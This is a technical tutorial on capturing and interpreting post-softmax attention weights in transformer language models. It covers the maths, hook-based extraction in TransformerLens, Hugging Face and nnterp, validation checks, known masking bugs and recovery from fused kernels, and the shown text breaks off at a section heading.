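# Extracting and interpreting post-softmax attention weights in transformer models

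## What a post-softmax attention weight is

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, most often text, and is the design behind today's large language models. Its characteristic operation is attention, which lets the computation at one position in the text use information from other positions. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets what share one position contributes to the result at another. The weights are called "post-softmax" because they are the output of the softmax function, which turns a list of arbitrary scores into numbers that are never negative and add up to one.

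Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* and remarked that attention might make models easier to interpret. People read the weights because they explicitly map which pieces of text draw on which. Older recurrent networks did not offer such a map. Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that the map can suggest a hypothesis about a model, which an experiment on the model then has to test.

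### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. These come from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands of entries and don't always match whole words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token when a space comes before it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when none does. In the Claude model that Luger, Kamath and colleagues examined at the AI company Anthropic in *HeadVis* (2026), the year 1776 becomes "1" and "776". Each token occupies one position in the sequence, and many models put a special sequence-start token at the first position. Attention weights connect positions, so a large weight may only connect two parts of the same number.

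The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token that might come next.

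A typical layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel (eight in the original transformer) and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLPs as processing information within a position and attention layers as moving it between positions. If a model completes a sentence correctly because of a name forty tokens back, an attention head, or a chain of them, carried the information forward.

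Attention moves information between positions, so the residual stream at a position soon holds information about other tokens as well as its own. A first-layer weight on the position of "cat" is a weight on the word "cat", but by the twentieth layer it is a weight on whatever the earlier layers have left at that position, which may concern other words entirely.

### One head, step by step

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$, written as a row of $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers (in practice the model rescales it first, a detail left aside here). Position $i$, which receives information, is the query position. Position $j$, from which the head reads, is the key position. The head has three learned matrices, and with them it computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position:

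$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

These vectors are short. In the original transformer each head maps 512 numbers down to 64.

The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of the query at one and the key at the other, divided by the square root of the key length $d_k$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep the spread of the dot products from growing with $d_k$. If the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With $d_k = 64$, the standard deviation is therefore 8, and a gap of 8 between two scores becomes a ratio of about 3,000 to 1 after the softmax. They suspected that when scores differ this much, the softmax leaves almost no gradient for training. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ brings the standard deviation back to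 1.

Many current models also add positional information at this step. With rotary position embeddings, a common method, the transformation that produces queries and keys changes with position. Kamath and colleagues caution that the scores then depend on positional information that is not in the residual stream.

A model that predicts the next token must not have access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. It therefore applies a causal mask, which sets the score to minus infinity wherever the key position comes after the query position. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so softmax gives those pairs a weight of exactly zero. The encoder half of the original transformer processes a whole sentence at once and has no causal mask.

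The softmax then converts each query position's scores into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n \le i} e^{s_{in}}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the key positions that query position $i$ can attend to. The weights from $i$ to those positions form a row, and the stacked rows for all query positions form the head's attention pattern on that input.

Two steps remain. The head adds up the value vectors in the proportions that the row gives, and a fourth learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$, converts the short result back to the full width of the residual stream:

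$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = r_i W_O$$

Vaswani and colleagues write the steps up to $r_i$ as a single expression for all positions together, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Their paper also describes the end of the layer a little differently, with the results of all the heads placed side by side and multiplied by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the products. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, use the same fact to write an attention layer as a double sum, over heads and key positions, of attention weight times projected value vector. Because the sum is exact, a researcher can isolate what one head added at one position,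 or the part of it that came from a single key position.

### A worked row

For example, a sequence might have four positions: the sequence-start token, "the", "cat" and "sat". In one head, the query at "sat" might produce scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 against the four keys.

| Key position | Token | Score $s$ | $e^{s}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sequence start | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 |
| 2 | the | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
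| 3 | cat | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 4 | sat | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The exponentials add up to 24.80, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. If the value vectors were only two numbers long, say (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), the weighted sum at "sat" would be about (0.89, 0.19).

This is the last row of a four-by-four pattern. The row for "cat" has three non-zero entries and the row for "the" has two. The sequence-start token can attend only to itself, so the first row is always 1, 0, 0, 0, whatever the score.

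### What the softmax discards and what it imposes

Adding 10 to every score in the worked row changes the scores to 13, 11, 10 and 10 but leaves the weights at 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04, because each exponential grows by the same factor $e^{10}$, which cancels in the division. Any part of the score that depends only on the query position cancels in the same way. The weights still preserve the differences between scores, since the logarithm of the ratio between two weights in a row equals the gap between their scores. Here $\ln(0.81/0.11)$ is about 2, which is 3 minus 1. A reader can therefore recover a row's scores from its weights up to an unknown constant. That constant may differ from one row to the next, so raw scores from different query positions have no common zero point.

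Doubling the scores to 6, 2, 0 and 0, by contrast, raises the first weight from 0.81 to about 0.98, because the overall size of the scores sets how sharply the row concentrates.

The softmax also makes each weight a share of the total, so the weight for a pair of positions depends on the scores of every position the query position can attend to. If the score of "the" rises from 1 to 3 and the other scores stay the same, the sequence-start token and "the" each get a weight of 0.48. The sequence-start token's weight has dropped from 0.81 to 0.48, although its key and the query have not changed. The number of positions has a similar effect. A score of 3 gives a weight of 0.81 against the three other positions in the original example, but only about 0.02 against 999 positions that all score 0.

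The weights must sum to one, so a head in standard attention cannot attend to nothing. Even if all four scores were −50, the weights would be 0.25 each. When no position contains anything useful to a head, much of its weight in trained models often goes to the first position, which researchers call an attention sink. Cunningham and Muça Cirone show this effect in the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B.

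### Activations, not parameters

In machine learning, "weights" usually means a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every input. A company that releases an "open-weight" model publishes these parameters. Attention weights are instead activations, which the model computes afresh for each input and normally throws away afterwards. Elhage and colleagues list a head's $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ as parameters and its attention pattern as an activation.

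One head of the original transformer has 131,072 parameters regardless of the text, in four matrices of 512 by 64 entries (or 64 by 512). Its attention pattern grows with the text, from 16 entries for the four-token example to more than four million for a text of 2,048 tokens. Because attention weights depend on the text, a researcher can't download them with the model and has to run the model on a chosen text to capture them. This is usually done with a hook, a function that the software calls at a set point in the computation.

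Software stores a layer's captured patterns as a tensor, an array with several indices. In TransformerLens, a library that interpretability researchers use, the documentation page *transformer_lens.components.attention* gives the order of the indices as batch, head, query position, key position. The batch index picks out one of several texts that the model processed together. Indices start at zero, so the entry [0, 5, 3, 0] is the weight from the fourth position to the first, in the sixth head, for the first text. If that head had produced the worked row, the entry would be 0.81. The weights sum to 1 over the last index, but their sum over the query index has no fixed value. Swapping the two position indices reverses which position attends to which.

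Names vary between libraries. TransformerLens uses "attention scores" only for the numbers just before the softmax and calls the numbers after it the "pattern". Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* calls the post-softmax weights "attentions" and describes them as one tensor per layer, with the same four indices.

One advantage of an attention pattern over most other activations is that each entry has a meaning fixed in advance, because it corresponds to a particular pair of positions. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no such meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour.

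### Where to read from and what to move

Queries and keys enter the computation only through their product, and the same holds for $W_V$ and $W_O$. Substituting the definitions from above into the formulas for the score and the head output gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \, W_Q W_K^{\top} \, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \, x_j \, W_V W_O$$

Elhage and colleagues used this to divide a head into two circuits, and most later work follows that division. The query-key (QK) circuit, $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, determines where the head attends. The output-value (OV) circuit, $W_V W_O$, determines what the head moves from a position once it attends there. Their paper writes these products in the opposite order because it uses column vectors. For all positions at once, the head output is $A X W_V W_O$, where $A$ is the attention pattern and $X$ the stacked residual streams. $W_V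 W_O$ transforms each position's vector separately, and $A$ takes weighted averages of the results across positions.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to justify treating a head's QK and OV circuits separately. If we record every attention pattern in a model that has only attention layers, then run it again with those patterns fixed, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, apart from the rescaling in layer normalization. The circuits are separate only within a head. They interact across layers because what one head adds to the residual stream can become part of a later head's queries and keys.

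The query position therefore affects only where information comes from, as Nanda explains in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Once the row of attention weights is set, the content that arrives depends on the key position and the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues found that this limit produces characteristic errors in one-layer models. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from either "in" or "at" and raises the probability of "mind" and "bay", as in "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The OV circuit receives "keep" in both cases, without the preposition, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

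The QK circuit and the softmax produce attention weights, and these weights alone may not be enough to support a claim about a head. Nanda notes that the term "previous-token head" describes only a head's attention pattern. Defining an induction head requires both the QK and OV circuits, because the head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence and raises the probability of that token coming next. Nanda also reports anti-induction heads, which have the same attention pattern but lower that probability.

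## Reading attention weights out with hooks

Most researchers run open-weight models in PyTorch, a library that builds networks out of modules. A module bundles parameters with a `forward` function that turns an input into an output. A transformer layer is a module, and so is the attention block inside it. A forward hook is a function that a researcher attaches to one module. PyTorch calls the hook with the module's input and output each time the module finishes. If the hook returns a tensor, PyTorch uses it in place of the module's output, but a hook that returns nothing leaves the run unchanged.

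A hook of this kind often misses the attention weights. Stripped to its essentials, the end of an attention module's `forward` function might look like this:

```python
scores = q @ k.transpose(-1, -2) / d_k ** 0.5 + mask
weights = scores.softmax(dim=-1)
z = weights @ v
return self.o_proj(z)
```

Here `weights` is a local variable that disappears when the function returns. The softmax is a function call, not a module, so a hook can't be attached to it. A hook on the whole block receives the residual stream as input and the block's output after the output projection has added the heads together. To read the weights, a researcher needs either a module whose code exposes them or a tool that can access values inside the function as it runs. The common libraries handle this differently, which affects whether the researcher can also read the scores or change the weights.

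### TransformerLens

The TransformerLens library passes each intermediate result through a small module called a "hook point". TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes it as an identity module, which returns its input unchanged, placed at a named position in the model. The softmax line above becomes something like `weights = self.hook_pattern(scores.softmax(dim=-1))`. An ordinary PyTorch hook on `hook_pattern` then receives the attention weights. Because the next line uses the module's output, the hook can also replace the weights before they are applied to the value vectors, which makes patching possible.

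The method `run_with_cache` attaches a saving hook to every hook point, runs the model once, removes the hooks and returns the logits together with a dictionary of activations. A name filter restricts what it saves:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
name = "blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("The keys to the cabinet are",
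                                      names_filter=name)
print(cache[name].shape)
```

The pre-softmax scores have a separate hook point, `hook_attn_scores`. Printing the pattern's shape is worthwhile because TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists its dimensions as `[head, query position, key position]`, while `run_with_cache` also keeps a batch dimension by default.

Older tutorials load models with a different class, `HookedTransformer`. It mapped every architecture onto a single implementation inside the library, so each new kind of model took substantial work and could differ from the original in small ways. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, introduced `TransformerBridge` as its replacement. The bridge keeps Hugging Face's own model code and adds hook points around it. Many names changed with it, though not the two that matter most here:

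| Tensor in layer 5 | `HookedTransformer` | `TransformerBridge` |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | `blocks.5.attn.hook_attn_scores` | same |
| Attention weights | `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` | same |
| Value vectors | `blocks.5.attn.hook_v` | `blocks.5.attn.v.hook_out` |
| Head outputs before $W_O$ | `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` | `blocks.5.attn.o.hook_in` |
| Residual stream entering the layer | `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.5.hook_in` |

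The TransformerLens documentation is inconsistent about the old names. According to the migration guide, they still work on a bridge as aliases, but *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* says they work only after a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`. By default, that call also converts the model's parameters to the form `HookedTransformer` used, after which the logits no longer match Hugging Face's. Passing `no_processing=True` enables the old names without changing the parameters.

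For models with rotary position embeddings, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the bridge uses TransformerLens' *position_embeddings_attention module* to recompute attention step by step instead of running Hugging Face's attention code. Hugging Face's module returns only post-softmax weights, so `hook_attn_scores` could not capture the pre-softmax scores from it. Because TransformerLens applies its own arithmetic to the original parameters, it makes sense to compare the resulting logits with Hugging Face's.

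Many off-by-one position errors come from tokenization. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the library adds a sequence-start token to text input by default, even for models trained without one. This shifts every later token one position to the right of where it would be in a Hugging Face run on the same string. Passing the same token IDs to both libraries, instead of the same text, prevents this.

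### Hugging Face Transformers

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the attention module returns a pair: the block's output and, if they are available, the attention weights. Availability depends on the backend, the routine that does the arithmetic. The default backend, `sdpa`, uses PyTorch's built-in attention function, which can call a fused kernel that never stores the pattern. The `eager` backend computes the full matrix in memory, which Hugging Face's *Attention backends* gives as the reason it scales poorly. A researcher who wants the weights therefore has to choose the slow backend and ask for them:

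```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name, attn_implementation="eager")

batch = tok("The keys to the cabinet are", return_tensors="pt")
out = model(**batch, output_attentions=True)
pattern = out.attentions[12][0, 5]   # layer 12, first text, head 5
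```

Calling `model.set_attn_implementation("eager")` switches a loaded model to the eager backend. The backends perform the same computation in different orders, so their logits differ only by rounding.

The `output_attentions` option itself uses forward hooks. According to Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs*, the library attaches one to each attention module and collects the second item of the module's output. Before February 2026, it instead replaced the modules' `forward` functions during each call and restored them afterwards. Cyrilvallez (2026), in *[core] Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation* found that when two threads ran one model this way, memory grew without limit and the captured outputs were "fully random". Attention weights saved while serving a model from several threads on an older release may therefore be wrong.

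A reply in the forum thread *How to access raw attention logits?* points out that `output_attentions` gives only post-softmax values, and that reading the pre-softmax scores takes custom hooks or a modified copy of the library. Editing the returned weights in a hook on the attention module has no effect on the model's output logits, because the module has already multiplied the weights by the value vectors when the hook runs.

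### NNsight and nnterp

NNsight is a library that runs a researcher's code interleaved with the model's forward pass. Inside a `with model.trace(...)` block, the researcher can refer to an internal value as if it already existed, and change or save it. The `source` feature extends this to intermediate variables inside a module's `forward` function, such as `weights`, without any change to the model's code. The same block can run remotely on a model too large for the researcher's own machine.

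The name and location of that variable differ between models. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, presents a thin layer over NNsight that looks after those differences for a range of architectures:

```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

model = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2", enable_attention_probs=True)
with model.trace("The keys to the cabinet are"):
    row = model.attention_probabilities[5][0, 3, -1].clone().save()
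```

In nnterp, the option `enable_attention_probs=True` makes the model use the eager backend. The attention weights tensor has the usual four indices. nnterp accesses it before the model uses it, so assigning to it changes the rest of the run. The `print_source()` command in nnterp's *Advanced Features* displays the surrounding code, so a researcher can confirm which line the weights come from.

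Dumas warns that access to attention probabilities is sensitive to implementation details. It can break if Hugging Face renames the variable in a new release, and it was still unfinished for a few architectures, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. A related change has already caused silent errors. Since version 4.54 of Transformers, Llama and Qwen layers have returned a single tensor instead of a tuple. Older scripts used `output[0]` to get the residual stream from the tuple. On a tensor, the same expression selects the first text in the batch, and the script may finish without an error but produce wrong numbers. nnterp therefore tests each model when it loads, including whether the attention probabilities sum to one. Dumas describes these tests as sanity checks, not guarantees.

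TransformerLens is probably most convenient when a study needs scores, weights and value vectors together. Hugging Face's option is enough for reading weights alone. NNsight and nnterp suit researchers who need to edit the weights while keeping the original model code.

### What comes back during generation

When a model generates text, it runs once for each new token. It normally keeps the keys and values of earlier positions in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, so each run after the first processes only the newest token. Each of these later runs has one query position and therefore produces one row of attention weights per head.

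Hugging Face's `generate` returns the weights as nested tuples, first by step and then by layer. The four indices in `attentions[0][0][0][0]` select the step, layer, text and head, respectively. For a prompt of six positions and five new tokens, each layer's tensor at step 0 has a 6-by-6 matrix per head. At step 1 each head has a single row of 7 weights, and at step 4 a row of 10. The fifth new token has no row because the model produced it at the last step and never processed it as input. Code written for a square matrix at every step will fail or, worse, average tensors that mean different things.

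A researcher can get one square pattern for the whole text by stacking the rows and filling the missing future entries with zeros, but it is simpler to run the model again on the finished text. The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier rows, so the second run gives the same weights up to rounding. TransformerLens does this second run when a user passes `return_cache=True` to `generate`. In NNsight, the user can loop over the generation steps inside the trace and save what they need from each.

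### Memory

The size of a full set of patterns grows with the square of the text length. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, has 1,024 heads. On a text of 8,192 tokens each head's pattern has $8{,}192^2$ entries, about 67 million, and each entry takes 2 bytes at 16-bit precision:

$$32 \times 32 \times 8{,}192^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 137 \text{ GB}$$

Nearly half of those entries are zeros above the diagonal, which the tensor still stores. An unfiltered `run_with_cache` also saves the scores, which at least doubles the total. For comparison, the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 16 GB at the same precision.

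Many questions concern only one query position, often the last, where the model predicts the next token. One row from every head takes

$$32 \times 32 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 17 \text{ MB}$$

`output_attentions` has no setting for this and returns every head in every layer. A user in the forum thread *Extract Attention Weights from a Specific Layer and Head Efficiently* ran into the problem while training a Llama model with a loss that depended on a single head. A custom hook can take only the needed part, because under the eager backend the attention module returns its weights anyway:

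```python
kept = {}

def keep_row(module, args, output):
    kept["L12H5"] = output[1][0, 5, -1].detach().clone().cpu()

handle = model.model.layers[12].self_attn.register_forward_hook(keep_row)
try:
    model(**batch)
finally:
    handle.remove()
```

The call to `clone()` is needed because a slice of a PyTorch tensor is a view onto the same memory, so saving the slice keeps the whole attention pattern in memory. Without the copy, a script that appears to save one row per layer can still use the full 137 GB. The call to `detach()` excludes the row from gradient computation, so someone who wants to train on the weights, like the forum user, has to leave it out.

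The TransformerLens equivalent is a function, attached to `hook_pattern` with `run_with_hooks`, that saves `pattern[:, 5, -1].clone()` and returns nothing. The bridge's `run_with_cache` also accepts `device="cpu"`, which moves saved tensors off the GPU, and `stop_at_layer`, which skips the layers above the one under study. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* lists another option, `pos_slice`, which limits a cache to chosen positions.

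These methods reduce how much the researcher stores, but the eager backend still builds the complete attention pattern for one layer at a time. In the example above, each layer takes 4.3 GB for the weights and at least as much again for the scores. This peak memory use often limits the length of text a researcher can study.

### Checking the capture

A wrong tensor often looks plausible, since almost any matrix of small positive numbers makes a reasonable heat map. Four tests catch most mistakes. The code below applies them to one layer, using the old TransformerLens names:

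```python
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)
tokens = bridge.to_tokens("The keys to the cabinet are")
L = "blocks.5.attn."
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(
    tokens, names_filter=lambda n: n.startswith(L))

A = cache[L + "hook_pattern"]   # batch, head, query, key
v = cache[L + "hook_v"]         # batch, key, head, d_head
z = cache[L + "hook_z"]         # batch, query, head, d_head
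n = A.shape[-1]
future = torch.ones(n, n, dtype=torch.bool, device=A.device).triu(1)

sums = A.sum(-1)
assert torch.allclose(sums, torch.ones_like(sums), atol=1e-4)
assert (A[..., future] == 0).all()
assert torch.allclose(torch.einsum("bhqk,bkhd->bqhd", A, v), z, atol=1e-4)
assert torch.allclose(logits, reference, atol=1e-3)
```

`reference` holds the logits from a separately loaded Hugging Face copy of the model, run on the same token IDs without hooks or a request for attention weights. The tolerances are for 32-bit floats. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding can change each weight by up to 0.4 percent, so row sums may differ from 1 by up to about 0.01.

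Each test misses faults that another one catches:

| Fault | Rows sum to one | Future weights are zero | Weights times values give the head output | Logits match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key indices swapped | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Scores read instead of weights | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Weights from the wrong layer | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Model ran without its causal mask | passes | fails | passes | fails |

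Extracted weights can fail a check for harmless reasons. Models with grouped-query attention have fewer value heads than query heads, so the values need repeating before they are multiplied by the weights. gpt-oss has attention sinks built into its softmax, according to Hugging Face's *gpt oss*, so its weights on real positions add up to less than one. Rows for padding, the filler tokens that make texts in a batch equal in length, may contain zeros or undefined values. Dropout, which is on during training for some models, sets random weights to zero and enlarges the rest, so `model.eval()` should be called first.

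None of the four tests detects a correct attention pattern with the wrong token labels. If the extra sequence-start token shifts every position by one, all four tests pass, but the researcher attributes each weight to the neighbouring word. The easiest way to find this error is to print the list of tokens beside one row of the attention matrix.

### The Llama masking bug

Until May 2024, requesting attention weights from a Llama model in Transformers could switch off its causal mask. The default `sdpa` routine can apply a causal mask itself if the caller sets a flag, so for text without padding the library set the flag and built no mask. But that routine doesn't return weights, so when a user passed `output_attentions=True`, the library fell back to its step-by-step code, which applies only a mask supplied by the caller. Since there was none, every position could attend to later positions.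 The model computed its output from these unmasked weights, so the logits were wrong too.

Transformers' *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* also fixed the Cohere, Gemma, DBRX and OLMo models, whose code had copied Llama's masking logic, and JetMoE. It added tests that the `sdpa` and `eager` outputs agree when a user requests the weights.

The bug very probably explains the output reported in the forum thread *Why are Llama2 attention weights not lower triangular?*. A user ran Llama 2 on "Cats chase dogs", which takes up six positions, and printed the first head of the first layer. The first row should have been 1 followed by five zeros, but it was 0.35, 0.20, 0.04, 0.12, 0.03 and 0.26, with most of the weight on later tokens that the model should not have had access to. A reply attributed this to the default `sdpa` backend, saying that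 "the causal mask is not returned".

The model failed to mask future positions, although that wording might suggest that only the printout was incomplete. Each of the six rows sums to one over all six positions, which can only happen if the softmax included the future positions in its denominator. The default backend, a single prompt without padding and a request for attention weights also match the conditions of the bug. The user found triangular patterns when running a copy of Llama 2 from outside Hugging Face, so the parameters were not at fault. The post gives no version number, so a little doubt remains.

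The first layer's weights can be corrected. Its scores depend only on the tokens and their positions, so dividing the permitted entries in each row by their sum gives the correct weights. The user's second row begins 0.3714 and 0.3745, so the correct weights are 0.498 and 0.502. This doesn't work from the second layer on, because the residual streams already contain information from later tokens.

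The final position may attend to everything before it, so its first-layer row is the same with or without a mask, and in deeper layers its row has no future entries to check. If a researcher saves only last rows, as suggested above, those rows will pass both the row-sum test and the future-position test even when the model runs without a mask. It is therefore worth saving one complete pattern for testing, and comparing logits in any case.

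Similar faults have appeared since. In 2025, Transformers' *In Llama4 fix wrongly inverted causal attention mask when using SDPA implementation* corrected a conversion that swapped permitted and forbidden positions. In 2026, a contributor to *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions* changed a small detail of a model's attention code and lost the causal mask, because Transformers builds no mask for a custom attention function unless the user registers a matching mask function. Without the causal mask, a model in training can use the tokens it should predict. Hugging Face's documentation now includes a warning about this. Failures that leave out the weights are less dangerous because nobody would mistake missing weights for a finding. For example, an early release of Transformers version 5 returned `None` instead of attention weights for the image-and-text model CLIP, and *Fix CLIPOutput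 attentions not being returned* later restored them.

### Hooks left attached

A PyTorch hook stays on its module until someone removes it. If a notebook cell attaches a hook and the researcher runs the cell three times, the module has three hooks. Duplicates of a hook that only saves a tensor waste time and memory, but three copies of a hook that halves a head's output divide that output by eight. An error mid-run can also skip the line that removes the hook, which is why the code above puts `handle.remove()` in a `finally` block.

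In TransformerLens, hooks attached through `run_with_hooks` or inside a `with model.hooks(...)` block disappear when the run or block ends. Hooks attached with `add_hook` remain until the user clears them, and those marked as permanent survive even an ordinary clearing. If an earlier experiment used `add_hook` to set a head to zero, the head stays at zero in every later experiment in the same session until the hook is cleared.

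The reference logits for detecting a leftover hook have to come from a freshly loaded model, because the hook affects the logits equally before and after a capture. Saving them to disk at the start of a project makes the comparison easy to repeat. Looking for leftover hooks directly has been less reliable since the change in February 2026. Transformers now installs its own hooks the first time a user requests attention weights and leaves them in place, inactive, so a hook on a module no longer indicates a problem.

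## Recovering weights from fast kernels and non-standard attention layers

The eager backend needs too much memory for long texts, and the fused kernels that most models use in practice never store the attention pattern. A researcher can still recompute the weights from the queries, the keys and one extra number per row.

### How a fused kernel avoids storing the pattern

A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. Moving big matrices between the two takes up much of attention's running time. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a kernel that loads keys and values one block at a time, computes the block's scores on the chip, updates the head output and discards the scores.

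The softmax makes this awkward, since its denominator includes keys that the kernel has not loaded yet. The kernel therefore keeps three running quantities for each query position: the largest score so far, $m$, the sum of exponentials measured relative to that score, $\ell$, and an output not yet divided by the sum, $O$. When a new block $J$ arrives, the new maximum is $m' = \max(m, \max_{j \in J} s_j)$, and the other two become

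$$\ell \leftarrow e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_{j \in J} e^{s_j - m'}, \qquad O \leftarrow e^{m-m'}O + \sum_{j \in J} e^{s_j - m'} v_j$$

After the last block, $O/\ell$ is the weighted sum of value vectors. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) stresses that this involves no approximation.

The worked row from earlier had scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0. With blocks of two keys, and the last two keys first so that the maximum changes along the way, the kernel goes through these values:

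| Block | $m$ | $\ell$ | $O$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" and "sat" | 0 | 2 | (2, 2) |
| sequence start and "the" | 3 | 1.235 | (1.100, 0.235) |

The second block raises the maximum from 0 to 3, so the kernel multiplies the old sum and the old output by $e^{-3}$, about 0.05, before adding the new block's terms. Dividing the output by the sum at the end gives (0.89, 0.19), the same head output as before. The kernel never holds all four weights at once, so a hook has no tensor to read.

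The kernel keeps the row's log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Here it is $m + \ln \ell = 3 + \ln 1.235$, or about 3.21. Training uses this number because the gradient computation requires the attention weights, which FlashAttention recomputes from the queries, the keys and the stored softmax statistics. A researcher can recompute the weights the same way.

### Recomputing the weights

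The recovery is one line:

$$a_{ij} = e^{\,s_{ij} - \text{LSE}_i}$$

For "the", which has a score of 1, the weight is $e^{1 - 3.21} = 0.11$, as in the original table. Once the log-sum-exp is known, computing a single weight takes one dot product. Computing a whole row takes one dot product per key, and the row's log-sum-exp can then be computed from the scores. Comparing that value with the kernel's is a stricter test than comparing weights, because an error that adds the same constant to every score in a row changes the log-sum-exp but not the weights.

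The comparison can go wrong if the scores and the log-sum-exp use different bases. According to *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026), FlashAttention implementations commonly multiply the scores by $\log_2 e$ to use the hardware's base-two exponential. If a kernel also returned its log-sum-exp in base two, the value for the worked row would be 4.63 instead of 3.21, and the weight on "the" would come out as 0.03.

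The scores themselves are easy to get wrong, because current models do more than take a dot product. The steps have to follow this order:

1. Normalize the queries and keys, if the model does so.
2. Apply the rotary position embedding.
3. Take the dot product and multiply by the model's scale, which is usually $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ but not always.
4. Apply soft-capping, if the model has it. This replaces a score $s$ with $c \tanh(s/c)$, so that no score exceeds the cap $c$.
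5. Set the scores of forbidden positions to minus infinity.
6. Subtract the log-sum-exp and exponentiate.

The order of steps 1 and 2 matters when normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, as it usually does. If normalization only rescaled the whole vector, the order wouldn't matter, because rotation preserves the vector's length. Masking before capping would turn minus infinity into $-c$ and give future positions a small weight.

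Step 2 can differ between layers of the same model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes full rotation with a base frequency of 10,000 in some layers and partial rotation with a base frequency of one million in others. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a quarter of the layers have no rotary embedding.

A custom attention function is a convenient place to capture queries and keys, because in most models Transformers calls it after the first two steps. The function below saves them and passes everything on to the fast routine:

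```python
from transformers.masking_utils import sdpa_mask
from transformers.integrations.sdpa_attention import sdpa_attention_forward
from transformers import AttentionInterface, AttentionMaskInterface

saved = {}

def capture_qk(module, query, key, value, attention_mask, **kwargs):
    saved[module.layer_idx] = (query[0].detach().cpu(),
                               key[0].detach().cpu(), kwargs.get("scaling"))
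    return sdpa_attention_forward(module, query, key, value,
                                  attention_mask, **kwargs)

AttentionInterface.register("capture_qk", capture_qk)
AttentionMaskInterface.register("capture_qk", sdpa_mask)
model.set_attn_implementation("capture_qk")
```

A second function carries out steps 3 to 6 for chosen query positions:

```python
def recover(q, k, rows, scale, cap=None, window=None, sink=None):
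    k = k.repeat_interleave(q.shape[0] // k.shape[0], dim=0)
    s = scale * q[:, rows].float() @ k.float().transpose(-1, -2)
    if cap is not None:
        s = cap * torch.tanh(s / cap)
    i, j = rows[:, None], torch.arange(k.shape[1])[None, :]
    hidden = j > i
    if window is not None:
        hidden = hidden | (j <= i - window)
    s = s.masked_fill(hidden, float("-inf"))
    lse = s.logsumexp(-1, keepdim=True)
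    if sink is not None:
        lse = torch.logaddexp(lse, sink[:, None, None])
    return (s - lse).exp()          # head, chosen query, key
```

For Llama-3.1-8B on 8,192 tokens, the queries and keys of all layers take about 2.7 GB, compared with 137 GB for the attention patterns. If only the last row of each pattern is needed, the keys and the last token's queries take roughly 0.5 GB.

### The mask that disappears

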